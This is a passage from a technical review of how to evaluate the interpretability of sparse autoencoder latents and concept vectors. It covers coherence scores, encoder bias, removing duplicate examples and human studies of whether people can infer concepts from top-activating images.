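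The squared length of w includes the weighted cosine of every pair twice, plus each image's product with itself. Subtracting v removes these self-products. For 65,536 images, this cut the calculation time from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

A latent can score well even if its weaker examples have little in common, because a pair of images with rescaled activations of 0.1 each has a weight of only 0.01. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show a latent whose strongest images are of polar bears and ice, while the weaker ones include sport and food, yet it ranked 426th of 8,192 latents.

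### Agreement with human judgement

Pach and colleagues checked the score against people's judgements by putting 1,000 questions to 71 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each question, three workers saw two grids, each showing the 16 images that most activated a different unit, and chose the set that "looks more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority decided.

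According to the preprint, the majority picked the unit with the higher score 79.0 per cent of the time. Agreement rose from 55.7 per cent when the scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5 per cent when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The conference version revises these figures to 82.8, 56.6 and 100.0 per cent. The revised figures are probably correct, because the preprint's own appendix lists 56 and 100 per cent for the smallest and largest score differences.

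Both overall figures assume that small and large differences are equally common, which isn't true of latents picked at random. In one of the SAEs that supplied latents for the study, the average score was 0.19 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so most random pairs would differ by less than 0.2. Agreement in that range was only 56 to 66 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Agreement over all random pairs would be closer to two thirds than to four fifths. The score is good for separating clean latents from very poor ones, but a poor guide to which of two middling latents is better.

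The workers also saw only the 16 strongest images, whereas the score uses the whole collection. The study therefore supports using the score to predict whether the top examples look alike, but it doesn't show that the workers could have named what the images had in common.

### Latents that respond to almost nothing, and neurons that respond to everything

A latent that is active on exactly two images has only one pair with any weight. The weight cancels out of the formula, and the score is simply the cosine between those two images. If they are two nearly identical photographs, the score is 1.00. (For a latent active on a single image there is no pair at all, and the algorithm returns 0.)

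Pach and colleagues varied the expansion factor, which is the number of latents divided by the length of the activation. At a factor of 64, the best latent scored 1.00 for both types of SAE at all five layers they tested. They take the rise in the best scores as a sign that wider SAEs find more monosemantic units. But at most of these layers, a factor of 64 means 65,536 latents, with about 22 active on each image. Over the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, each latent is active on an average of only 17 images, compared with nearly 1,000 at a factor of 1. With so many latents and so few images each, some will respond to two or three near-duplicates by luck, which probably explains the scores of 1.00.

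The worst scores support the same conclusion. They were about 0.01 in most layers for a factor of 1, but between −0.10 and −0.14 for a factor of 64. Averages over small samples are more likely to be extreme, whether high or low. The average latent in the later layers scored no better at a factor of 64 than at a factor of 4.

One safeguard is to report how many images a score depends on. The ratio u²/v, calculated from totals that Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues already compute, expresses this as an equivalent number of equally active images. In the worked example the ratio is 2.2, a warning that the score of 0.77 depends almost entirely on one pair.

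The opposite problem affects a network's original neurons, which respond to some extent to almost every image. Pach and colleagues report that CLIP's original neurons score 0.01 at best, far below SAE latents. These low scores are weak evidence for their conclusion that SAEs separate concepts much better, though the conclusion may well be true. If a neuron's activations follow a bell curve over 50,000 images, an ordinary image gets a rescaled activation of about 0.5, and an ordinary pair gets a weight of about 0.25. The 16 strongest images form 120 pairs with weights near 1, out of 1.25 billion pairs, so the score would hardly change even if all 16 showed the same parrot.

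The raw neurons' scores averaged 0.0135 with a standard deviation of only 0.0003 at one layer, and were nearly as uniform at the others. Neurons can't all be so equally incoherent, so the score is almost certainly measuring the average similarity between arbitrary images, which is the same for every neuron. Computing clarity on each unit's 16 strongest images would be a fairer comparison.

### Specific concepts score higher than broad ones

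A coherence score is biased towards narrow concepts. A latent that responds to all birds represents a single concept just as much as one that responds only to robins, but robins look more alike than birds in general do.

Using iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things sorted by species, Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE, which arranges its latents in nested groups so that a small first group has to reconstruct the activations on its own and later groups add detail. The average MonoSemanticity score rose steadily from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last, and the highest score in each group rose from 0.11 to 0.76. The images that activated later latents also tended to show more closely related species. Pach and colleagues conclude that the last groups contain the most specialised latents. A low score therefore can't distinguish a latent for a broad category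 from one that mixes unrelated things.

This matters more once researchers train models to raise the score. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues add a term to the SAE's training objective that rewards a high average MonoSemanticity score in each batch of images. Most latents then score higher, but this result is circular, like the high alignment scores of vectors that training had pulled towards their neighbours. The added term could also push an SAE towards narrow latents instead of useful broad ones.

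They also report class purity, which the training doesn't directly reward. It is the share of the images activating a latent that belong to the most common class among them. Class purity improved for every combination of encoder and SAE they tried, in the best case from 0.152 to 0.723. This is better evidence that the latents changed in a way people would recognise, although class purity favours narrow concepts too. A latent that detected grass perfectly would have low purity, because grass appears in images of rabbits, horses and golfers.

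### The choice of encoder

The MonoSemanticity score depends on which network supplies the embeddings. The preprint scores the same SAEs with DINOv2 and CLIP. These are the results for the last layer of the CLIP model under study, using a BatchTopK SAE (which limits the average number of active latents per image) with an expansion factor of 4.

| Units | Scored with DINOv2 | Scored with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
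| Average raw neuron | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Average latent | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Best latent | 0.78 | 0.87 |

A raw neuron scores higher with CLIP as the encoder than the average latent does with DINOv2, because of the anisotropy described in the previous section. Filus and Pokuciński computed the score with three encoders and found that it was highest with CLIP, then BLIP2, then DINOv3, which is also the order of the encoders' anisotropy. They conclude that anisotropic encoders inflate the score without the latents being more monosemantic.

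A simple rescaling, (MS − m)/(1 − m), removes much of the inflation, where m is the average cosine between arbitrary images. A unit no better than chance then scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. With the raw neurons' average as m, the average latent scores 0.18 with DINOv2 and 0.25 with CLIP, and the best latents score 0.78 and 0.75, respectively.

The inflation also has little effect on rankings made with a single encoder. Pach and colleagues scored the units from their user study with both encoders and grouped the questions by the difference in DINOv2 scores. Within each group, the two encoders' agreement with the workers differed by at most six percentage points. But a gap of 0.2 to 0.3 between two units' scores went with 71 per cent agreement for DINOv2 and 93 per cent for CLIP. A fixed cut-off for calling a latent "monosemantic" therefore makes sense only for a specified encoder.

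Later papers use different encoders. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) uses MetaCLIP, a relative of CLIP, to score latents for both images and text. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) uses whichever encoder the SAE was trained on, so that the score measures similarity in the space the SAE decomposes. This is coherent, but the score is no longer an independent check by a second network, because images that strongly activate the same latent will be somewhat alike in that space even if people can see nothing they share. The two papers' scores can't be compared with each other or with those of Pach and colleagues.

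### Comparing images by the latents they share

Filus and Pokuciński propose the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, which needs no outside encoder. It represents each image by the set of latents active on it and treats two images as similar if their sets overlap. The score is named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who modelled the similarity of two objects by counting the features they share and the features that only one of them has.

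A latent counts as active on an image if its activation exceeds its average over the training data. For two images with sets A and B, the similarity is

|A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α |A \ B| + β |B \ A|)

where A ∩ B contains the latents active on both images, and A \ B contains those active only on the first. Filus and Pokuciński set α and β to 1, so the similarity is the number of shared latents divided by the number active on at least one image. If two images have ten active latents each and share six, it is 6/14, or 0.43. The score of a latent is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of the images on which it is active.

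The new score mostly ranks latents in a similar order to the MonoSemanticity score, though the agreement depends on the model. Filus and Pokuciński compared the two in 18 SAEs for each of three models, using the model itself as the encoder for the older score. The rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for DINOv3, with all but two above 0.75. They ranged from 0.62 to 0.82 for BLIP2 and from 0.22 to 0.90 for CLIP, the most anisotropic of the three.

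In one case where the scores disagreed, one DINOv3 latent responded to islands and musical instruments, and another to a mix of animals, textures, boats and food. The older score gave both about 0.3, with the second slightly higher. The Tversky score ranked them more sensibly, giving the first 0.12 and the second 0.05.

As a further check, Filus and Pokuciński show that latents with higher Tversky scores activate on images whose embeddings vary less, with correlations often stronger than −0.9. This amounts to a second comparison with an embedding-based coherence score, because the variance within a set of unit-length embeddings is determined by the average cosine between its members.

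The Tversky score also needs to be compared with a chance level. Every image in the comparison activates the latent being scored, so any two images share at least one latent. With ten active latents per image, the similarity can't fall below 1/19, or about 0.05, whereas with 64 it can fall to 0.008. These minimums matter because the average score in one SAE with about 32 active latents per image was only 0.084. Filus and Pokuciński found that SAEs limited to exactly ten active latents per image scored much higher than those with larger limits, but part of that difference comes from the higher minimum. Latents that respond to nearly every image would also raise the overlap between any two images. Subtracting the average overlap between arbitrary images would correct for both effects.

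### Shared context without a shared concept

Filus and Pokuciński expect the Tversky score to work because a latent for bird wings will often be active alongside latents for beaks and feathers. But this means examples can score well because they share a context, even if they don't share the concept.

A latent might respond to beaks in half its images and to twigs in the other half, where every image shows a bird in a tree. If each image activates ten latents and any two images share seven of them, the latent scores 7/13, or 0.54. A second latent responds only to the colour red, in pictures of cars, apples and dresses that have no other active latent in common. It scores 0.05, the lowest possible value, even though it represents a single concept and the first latent does not.

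An SAE that splits one concept across several latents would cause a similar problem, because those latents would always be active together and inflate each other's scores. Filus and Pokuciński suggest using the variance of the embeddings to detect such degenerate cases. This wouldn't catch the latent for beaks and twigs, though, because embeddings of whole images also reflect the bird and the tree. The MonoSemanticity score has the same weakness. Dreyer and colleagues reduce it by using crops, provided that the crops isolate the part of the image that matters.

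A more direct test would add pictures of birds in trees that do not activate the latent. If these overlap with the activating pictures as much as the activating pictures overlap with each other, the score is measuring context.

### Scoring text against non-activating examples

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, use a contrast of this kind for language models, although their non-activating texts are random and don't match the context of the activating ones. Their example embedding scoring starts with a set of texts that activate a latent and a set that don't. It then takes one more text of each kind as a query, q₊ and q₋, and measures whether each query is closer to its own set:

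Δ₊ = average cosine of q₊ with the activating texts − average cosine of q₊ with the non-activating texts

Δ₋ = average cosine of q₋ with the non-activating texts − average cosine of q₋ with the activating texts

If q₊ has an average cosine of 0.50 with the activating texts and 0.40 with the others, Δ₊ is 0.10. An encoder that raised every cosine by the same amount would leave Δ₊ unchanged, so this score is partly protected against the inflation that affects the MonoSemanticity score.

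Paulo and Belrose repeat this with different sets and queries and summarise the results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating text ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. Guessing would score 0.5. They tested SAEs at four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. In each comparison, they drew all the activating texts from the same decile, or tenth, when ranked by activation strength. They also tried to tell the deciles apart.

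The results were poor. Most AUROCs were close to 0.5, even between deciles that were far apart, though the highest decile had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.70. Over 56 latents, the scores had a correlation of 0.48 with how well people could spot a non-activating text among activating ones. With so few latents, the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.25 to 0.66. A large language model doing the same task as the people reached 0.84.

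The likely cause is that an embedding represents a whole passage, whereas a latent may respond to a single token in it. Paulo and Belrose mark the activating tokens with brackets, but their embedding model has only 22 million parameters and was never trained to interpret such marks. A latent could respond consistently to a comma after a surname in legal judgments, football reports and recipes, yet their embeddings would have almost nothing in common. The method is very fast and should work better for latents that respond to a topic. However, a low score for a text latent is only weak evidence that a person would not understand its examples.

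## Removing duplicates from the same source

Alignment and coherence scores both treat K examples as K pieces of evidence. If the ten nearest patches are all crops of one photograph of a rabbit, they will score well on both measures but provide evidence about only that photograph. The usual fix is to show only one patch from each source (the whole image or document), though this doesn't catch every kind of duplicate.

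### Why one picture can fill the list

Neighbouring windows cover nearly the same pixels, so their activations and scores are similar. Windows 164 pixels wide that start 16 pixels apart share 148 pixels, or 90 per cent of their width. If one window's activation is close to the concept vector, its neighbours' activations usually are too, and those neighbours take the next places in the ranking.

Yeh and colleagues give these two figures for VGG-16 together with a 7 by 7 grid of activations, but the three can't describe the same layer. A picture 224 pixels wide has room for 14 positions at a spacing of 16. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula that shows where the mismatch arises:

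patch width = 1 + Σ (k − 1) · S

The sum runs over the layers, k is the width of a layer's filter, and S is the spacing of that layer's inputs, measured in pixels of the original picture. At the start of VGG-16's fifth block, the patch width is 100 and the spacing is 16. Each of the block's three convolutions has a filter width of 3 and adds 32 pixels, bringing the patch width to 132, 164 and then 196. The pooling layer at the end adds another 16 pixels and doubles the spacing to 32.

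| Layer in the fifth block | Patch width | Spacing | Grid | Width shared by neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolution | 164 | 16 | 14 by 14 | 90% |
| Final pooling | 212 | 32 | 7 by 7 | 85% |

The 164-pixel patches therefore belong to the grid of 196 activations at the second convolution, and the grid of 49 after pooling has larger patches. Patches overlap heavily in both grids, with 100 of the 196 and all 49 containing the centre of the picture.

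These widths overstate how much of the picture matters to each activation. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the pixels' influence follows a bell curve, with most of it coming from a fraction of the nominal patch. If most of the influence came from the middle 60 pixels, neighbours 16 pixels apart would overlap by 73 per cent instead of 90. In Inception-V3, the classifier for the animal pictures, the nominal patch at the last layer is 1,311 pixels wide, several times the width of the picture. Every activation there depends at least slightly on the whole picture, so two patches can have similar activations even if the crops on display don't overlap.

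Text has the same problem. If ten-word runs start at every word, neighbouring runs share nine words. This overlap affects the word counts that Yeh and colleagues use to interpret their concepts. One use of "worst" can appear in ten overlapping runs, so the word's 168 appearances among the 500 nearest runs could come from as few as 17 uses.

### One patch per source

Yeh and colleagues show only the best patch from each picture, "to increase the diversity". As an algorithm, the rule is:

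1. Score all the patches and sort them from highest to lowest.
2. Take the next patch in the ranking. Add it to the list if its source isn't there yet, and skip it otherwise.
3. Repeat step 2 until the list contains K patches, which will come from K different sources.

The first patch that the search meets from any source is also that source's best, so there is no need to compare patches within a source. Suppose K is 3 and the ranking begins like this:

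| Patch | Score | Shown without the rule | Shown with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, first window | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| Image A, second window | 0.94 | yes | no |
| Image A, third window | 0.93 | yes | no |
| Image B, best window | 0.85 | no | yes |
| Image C, best window | 0.78 | no | yes |

The rule lowers the alignment score from 0.94 to 0.86 but raises the number of independent examples from one to three, so the filtered list is better evidence.

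Removing duplicates can never raise the alignment score, because the original list already contains the K highest-scoring patches, but it can lower the score enough to make a concept fail a cut-off. If the best window of image C scored 0.55, the average after removal would be 0.78, and a concept that had easily passed a cut-off of 0.8 would fail. Anyone who reports an alignment score therefore needs to say whether they computed it before or after removing duplicates.

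Yeh and colleagues describe removing duplicates as a way of choosing which patches to show, and their definition of the score doesn't mention it. If they computed the score before removing duplicates, it describes a different set of patches from the one readers see. At 49 patches per picture, six pictures could supply all of the roughly 269 patches in their average. They set that number to half the average class size, which makes most sense if they guessed that half the pictures in a class show the concept, but that reasoning works only if each picture counts once.

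How far down the ranking the search goes also matters, because the top patches may come from only a few images. *Module saev*, the documentation of a Python package for training SAEs on image models, describes a search that records the 128 strongest patches for each latent and then saves the unique images they come from. In its main example, each image has 49 patches, so 128 patches could come from only three images. Keeping a running record of the best patch in each image would avoid this shortage.

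### The effect on coherence scores

Duplicates inflate coherence scores because each pair of patches from the same source adds a high similarity to the average. If w is the average cosine within a source, b is the average cosine between sources, and f is the share of pairs that come from the same source, the clarity score is

b + f · (w − b)

Repeated patches from one source can raise a latent's clarity even though the latent has not changed. Suppose a latent responds to dogs, patches of different dogs have a cosine of 0.5, and crops of the same dog have a cosine of 0.95. Ten patches of different dogs give a clarity of 0.5. If five of the ten patches show the same dog, 10 of the 45 pairs share a source, and clarity rises to 0.6. If eight show the same dog, 28 pairs share a source, and clarity rises to 0.78.

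Duplicates that make a latent look clearer than it is can also make it look more mixed, because they can raise the polysemanticity score, which measures how far the examples split into two groups. Splitting ten different dogs into two groups of five gives a polysemanticity of 0.17. If five of the ten images are instead crops of one dog, and the other five show different dogs, the crops form a tight cluster and the score doubles to 0.34.

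### Copies with different names

The one-patch rule depends on knowing which patches share a source, so it fails if the same content appears under two names. For example, the corpus may contain one photograph at two sizes, video frames saved as separate pictures, or thousands of web pages with the same licence text.

The appendix of Yeh and colleagues lists seven runs for the concept they interpret as direct criticism of a film, and "wasting my time with a comment but this movie" appears twice. This is most likely because the corpus contains the same review twice, in which case a limit of one run per review wouldn't remove the repeat.

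Hashing finds such copies with the least computation, by reducing each item to a short code and comparing the codes. For text, the simplest version looks for exact matches. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which trains on examples of SAE latents in language models, ranks the examples by activation, removes snippets that are identical apart from case and spacing, and keeps up to 12. This catches boilerplate from different documents, which the one-patch rule would miss. But each snippet extends up to 18 tokens on either side of the token with the strongest activation, so two overlapping snippets centred on different tokens of the same document would both be kept.

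A single changed name or date also prevents an exact match. Comparing the sets of short word sequences in the two texts is more robust. A 64-word passage contains 62 sequences of three words. If a copy differs by one word in the middle, the two passages share 59 of their 65 distinct sequences, or 91 per cent. For pictures, a common method shrinks each one to a tiny greyscale image and records which pixels are brighter than their neighbours. Resizing or compression usually changes the resulting code very little, but cropping or mirroring changes it a lot.

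Embeddings catch more of these cases. A second network embeds every candidate, and the search drops any candidate whose cosine with an earlier one is above a limit such as 0.9. This takes more computation, but only the few hundred best candidates for each concept need it. A more serious problem is that the filter can remove good evidence. Stop signs in fifty different towns look nearly the same, so a latent for stop signs should have nearly identical examples. The filter also limits the coherence score. If no two remaining examples have a cosine above 0.9, their clarity can't exceed 0.9 when measured with the same embeddings.

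### Trading closeness for variety

Maximal marginal relevance, a method from document search, has no fixed limit. It picks the highest-scoring patch first, and then repeatedly picks the patch with the highest value of

λ · (score against the concept) − (1 − λ) · (similarity to the closest patch already chosen)

The weight λ sets how much closeness to the concept counts relative to variety. Suppose the first window of image A is already on the list, and a fourth image, D, matches the concept rather poorly.

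| Candidate | Score | Similarity to the first window | Value at λ = 0.5 | Value at λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A, second window | 0.94 | 0.97 | −0.015 | 0.367 |
| Image B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.025 | 0.355 |
| Image C | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.366 |
| Image D | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.300 |

With equal weights, the method picks image D, the worst match of the four, because D looks least like the first patch. At λ = 0.7, it picks the duplicate. A good λ is hard to choose and would differ between concepts and between encoders. The resulting variety also isn't evidence that the concept is broad, because the method selects for variety.

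Maximal marginal relevance helps give a person a quick impression of the range of inputs near a vector. For examples meant to define a concept, keeping one patch per source and checking for copies is a better default, because it changes the ranking less and is easier to describe.

### Requiring several sources

Another approach is to discard the whole concept if its examples come from too few sources. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) did this in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. Their method, ACE, finds concepts by clustering pieces of pictures. For each of 100 classes, they took 50 pictures and divided each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. Only segments from different divisions overlap, so the same piece of lawn can appear at three sizes. They then sorted each class's segments into 25 clusters and kept the 40 segments nearest to each cluster's centre.

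Some clusters consisted of many segments of the same grass in a single picture. Ghorbani and colleagues removed such clusters because they don't represent a common concept for the class. A cluster survived if it met one of three conditions:

- its segments came from more than half of the pictures;
- they came from more than a quarter of the pictures, and there were more than 50 of them;
- there were more than 100 of them.

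The last two conditions must refer to the cluster before trimming, because a cluster trimmed to 40 could never meet them. The last condition also has no minimum number of pictures. One picture yields up to 145 segments, so a cluster of segments from a single very large lawn could in principle pass.

This filter suits ACE, which aims to explain how a network recognises a whole class. It is less suitable for finding out more generally what a network has learned, because some real concepts occur in only one source. A language model might have a latent for the characters of a novel that appears only once in the corpus. Requiring several sources would delete that latent. The one-patch rule would keep it but show one passage from the novel followed by nine weak and unrelated texts, and most people would conclude that the latent has no clear meaning.

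A simple remedy is to print next to each example how many other patches from its source the rule removed. If the rule removed 200 patches from the first example's source and none from the others, the viewer can see that the concept may be specific to one source. Listing the scores also helps, since they would drop sharply after the first example.

### Practice in SAE tools

Current tools for SAEs handle duplicates inconsistently. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the latents of language models, draws its examples for one Gemma-2-2B SAE from 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens each. The prompts come from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text, and several could come from the same long document. *SAEDashboard*, which generates similar pages, lets users set the number of prompts and the batch size, but none of the key options in its description removes duplicates.

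*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) draws ten texts at random from the 100 strongest to avoid relying on the top of the ranking. This helps if one document fills only the first ten places, because the sample will then include it once on average. If the document fills 50 of the 100 places, it will still appear five times on average.

Duplicates are especially harmful when some examples are used to write an explanation and others to test it. In *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to pick out the texts that activate it. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the procedure takes the 12 non-overlapping windows that activate the latent most strongly and uses ten of them to write the description. The other two go into the test set, along with two weaker activating windows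 and ten random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses the same pipeline and also keeps the texts for writing the description separate from those for testing it.

But windows that don't overlap can still come from one document, or from two copies of it. Suppose the ten strongest windows all contain the same licence text, and so do two of the test windows. The description "text of a software licence" would identify both, even if the latent responds to a legal phrase that also occurs in contracts and court judgments. If the random windows don't activate the latent, a judge that picks nothing is right about 10 of the 14 test windows, or 71 per cent. Recognising the two copies raises this to 86 per cent. Putting all windows from a document and its copies on the same side of the split would prevent this.

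### Duplicate concept vectors

Sometimes the vectors themselves are duplicates. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares two SAEs of different sizes trained on the language model GPT-2. It gives an example of two latents with very similar decoder directions that respond strongly to the same inputs. Displaying both gives the viewer nearly the same list of examples twice, and removing duplicates within each list does not fix this.

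Yeh and colleagues removed duplicates with their 0.95 cut-off, leaving 53 of 70 concepts, before measuring how much each concept contributes to recovering the classifier's predictions. The order matters because their measure gives interchangeable concepts equal credit. If grass contributes 0.2 in total, two identical grass vectors get 0.1 each, and both may drop out of the list of important concepts.

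A cosine similarity cut-off of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, and the result can depend on the order of removal. Suppose vectors A and C lie 15 degrees from B on opposite sides. Removing B leaves both A and C, which are 30 degrees apart, whereas removing A and C leaves only B. Vectors that contain the average activation also need to be centred first, or the similarity between distinct concepts may exceed the cut-off.

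The cut-off also misses vectors that point in opposite directions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the ten most frequently active latents in SAEs for GPT-2 small often include pairs with a cosine close to −1. The less active latent of each pair always seemed uninterpretable, and the paper conjectures that it exists to cancel out spurious activity in the other. Taking the absolute value of the cosine would find these pairs, but automatically deleting one latent from each would be a mistake, since some opposite directions may both be meaningful.

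The network may also distinguish concepts that look like duplicates to people. ACE found three separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces, all with similarly high importance for the class. Ghorbani and colleagues leave open whether the network distinguishes them or whether they should be merged into one ocean concept. It is therefore better to compare two vectors with similar examples before deleting either.

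### Outliers that appear in many lists

Very different vectors can also share examples, because a few unusual inputs score highly in many directions. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked 164,246 Quora questions for each of 768 neurons in the language model BERT and took the top ten. The resulting 7,680 places held only 4,551 distinct sentences, whereas independent random draws would give about 7,500.

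One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured how far each sentence's activation was from the others on average, and the most distant 1 per cent of sentences filled 48 per cent of the top-ten places. Scaling activations to length one probably wouldn't help much, because they found that the top sentences were generally the same with and without scaling.

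Removing duplicates within a list can't solve this, since each list already contains ten different sentences and the repeats are across lists. Several of the neurons had top sentences with nested quotation marks, so someone who examined them one by one might conclude that BERT has several neurons for quotation. The lists are weak evidence for that, because the same few outliers appear in several of them.

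Outliers may be the only instances of a rare concept, so it is safer to keep them in the corpus, print next to each example how many other lists it appears in, and give less weight to those that appear in dozens. Even removing them wouldn't make the remaining examples reliable. When Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 1 or 10 per cent of sentences, neurons still seemed to have clear meanings that changed from one corpus to another.

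## What people can infer from the nearest examples

Researchers can calculate whether a set of examples is close to the vector, coherent and free of duplicates, but they need human participants to test whether a person who looks at the examples will infer the right concept. They also need to know what the right concept is, and for a real network they usually don't. Some have planted known concepts in artificial pictures. Others have asked people to predict a network's activations on new pictures, because those predictions can be checked without agreeing on a name for the concept.

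### Planted shapes

Yeh and colleagues generated pictures containing up to 15 different shapes, such as a cross. Each shape appears with probability one half, in one of seven colours and at a random position. Every picture has 15 labels, which depend only on the first five shapes. For example, one label is true if exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present. A network that predicts the labels needs to detect only these five shapes, so a good method should find one vector for each.

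They compared their method with k-means, principal component analysis and two versions of ACE, the clustering method of Ghorbani and colleagues. The first version clusters image segments, as the original does, and the second clusters the same patches as the other methods. Each method supplied five vectors.

Twenty graduate students who knew some machine learning took part. For each vector, a student saw the ten nearest neighbours and picked the most common and coherent shape from the list of 15. Each student answered ten questions, five for each of two methods, and eight students judged each method.

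| Method | Correct concepts (of 5) | Agreed concepts (of 5) | Match score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.875 | 4.375 | 0.876 |
| k-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| ACE with patches | 3.0 | 4.625 | 0.741 |
| ACE with segments | 2.75 | 4.75 | not reported |

"Correct" is the number of relevant shapes that a student named at least once. A student who answers 1, 2, 5, 7 and 5 scores 3, because shape 7 is irrelevant and shape 5 counts only once. "Agreed" is the number of a student's answers that match the most common answer among the eight students. Students who picked shapes at random would average about 1.5 correct and 1.3 agreed.

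The students seem to have read the examples from ACE with segments well, even though they named an average of only 2.75 of the five relevant shapes. They agreed with the majority on an average of 4.75 concepts, which means that 38 of the 40 answers matched. The standard deviation of the correct count was 0.46, which is possible only if six students named three relevant shapes and two students named two. The simplest explanation is that the majority's answers covered three relevant shapes, and that each of the two dissenting answers missed one of them. In that case, the score was low because the vectors represented only three of the five shapes.

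Yeh and colleagues give reasons of this kind for the low counts. Two of the ACE vectors had the same shape in their examples, and one k-means vector had a shape that was irrelevant to the labels. A student who correctly identifies the shape in such examples still gets no credit for it. One of the vectors from principal component analysis had two shapes in all ten neighbours, so students had no good way to choose between them. This probably explains why the method had the lowest agreement.

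The study shows that ten neighbours can be enough to identify a concept, but the conditions were very favourable. The shapes varied independently of each other and of their colours. If ten pictures all contain a cross, the chance that a particular other shape also appears in all ten is 1 in 1,024, and the chance that all ten crosses have the same colour is about 1 in 40 million. In photographs, grass appears together with green and daylight, so more photographs of grass won't show which of them a vector stands for. The students also chose from a list of shapes, so, like Wittgenstein's learner who already knows that a word names a colour, they didn't have to work out whether a vector stood for a colour, a texture or a position.

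### How the match score works

The match score in the table's last column measures, without human judges, how well a vector detects a planted shape. Yeh and colleagues call it "automated alignment", but it is unrelated to the alignment score described earlier.

For a vector c and a picture with patches x₁ to x_T, they take the highest inner product between c and any patch. If it exceeds a threshold e, they predict that the picture contains the shape v:

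Match(c, v) = share of pictures in which "maxₜ c · xₜ > e" agrees with "v is present"

Suppose four pictures have highest inner products of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and only the first and third contain a cross. With a threshold of 0.5, the prediction is wrong only for the second picture, so the match is 0.75. Yeh and colleagues take the vector with the best match for each of the five relevant shapes and average the five match values.

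A useless vector has a match of about 0.5, because each shape appears in half the pictures. A method that detected three of the five shapes perfectly and the other two at chance would score 0.8, and one that detected four perfectly and the fifth at chance would score 0.9. The real scores are a little lower, at 0.741 for the version of ACE with three correct concepts and about 0.87 for the two methods with nearly four. The match score and the students' answers therefore give similar estimates of how many shapes each method found.

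The match score can also reveal problems that can't be seen in the ten nearest neighbours. For example, a vector might respond most strongly to a few red crosses but respond equally to all other crosses and to circles. Its ten nearest neighbours would all show crosses, but no threshold could separate the pictures with crosses from those with circles.

The score is too generous in one respect, though, because it counts whichever of c and −c matches better. If −c detects crosses, the score is high even though the patches nearest to c would not show crosses, and a person looking at them would be unlikely to guess the shape. The score also requires labels for the true concepts, so it is no use for a vector whose meaning nobody knows.

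### Predicting a network's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested understanding without any planted concepts. They used feature maps from the image classifier Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet. A feature map is the grid of numbers that one filter produces as it passes over a picture, and they averaged each grid to get a single activation per picture. People interpret these units by looking at the pictures that activate them most, as they do with concept vectors, although the units did not come from a search.

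In the main version of the task, a participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a feature map and nine from the opposite end of its activation range. Two new photographs, one from each end, appear between the two sets. The participant picks the one they think strongly activates the feature map, and then learns whether they were right. Random guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

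The researchers mainly wanted to evaluate feature visualisation, which produces synthetic images by repeatedly adjusting an image to raise a unit's activation. They included natural photographs as a simple baseline. In the first experiment, ten people who were familiar with this kind of network judged 45 feature maps. They chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with natural reference images and 82 per cent with synthetic ones. Without reference images, they were close to chance. Natural images also made them more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

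Some correct answers are lucky guesses. If people toss a coin whenever they don't know the answer, a score of 92 per cent correct means they knew it 84 per cent of the time, and a score of 82 per cent means they knew it 64 per cent of the time.

The natural images may have had an unfair advantage, since the two test images were also natural. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that they aim to explain how units respond to natural inputs. The reply is fair if the purpose is to predict behaviour on ordinary photographs. The result is encouraging for nearest-neighbour examples, which don't need an image generator or the tuning that makes synthetic images look good.

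People can pass this test without any idea of what the unit represents, because they can match a test photograph to the reference images if they share a colour or texture. After looking through individual feature maps, Borowski and colleagues write that they "are often surprised that participants identified the correct image", and they don't know how the participants did it.

### More examples and opposite examples

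A second experiment, with 23 participants (ten experts and 13 lay people), covered 80 feature maps. Participants saw either one or nine strongly activating images, with or without the same number from the opposite end of the activation range.

| Reference images | Natural | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | 65% |
| Nine from each end | 91% | 72% |

(The paper gives the 65 per cent figure as 64 in one place.) The full display added 18 percentage points with natural images and about seven with synthetic ones. Showing nine images instead of one tended to help, as did adding images from the opposite end. With nine natural images from each end, the result was almost the same as in the first experiment, but with synthetic images it was ten points lower. The two experiments used different people and mostly different feature maps, so results for synthetic images may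 depend more on which units researchers pick.

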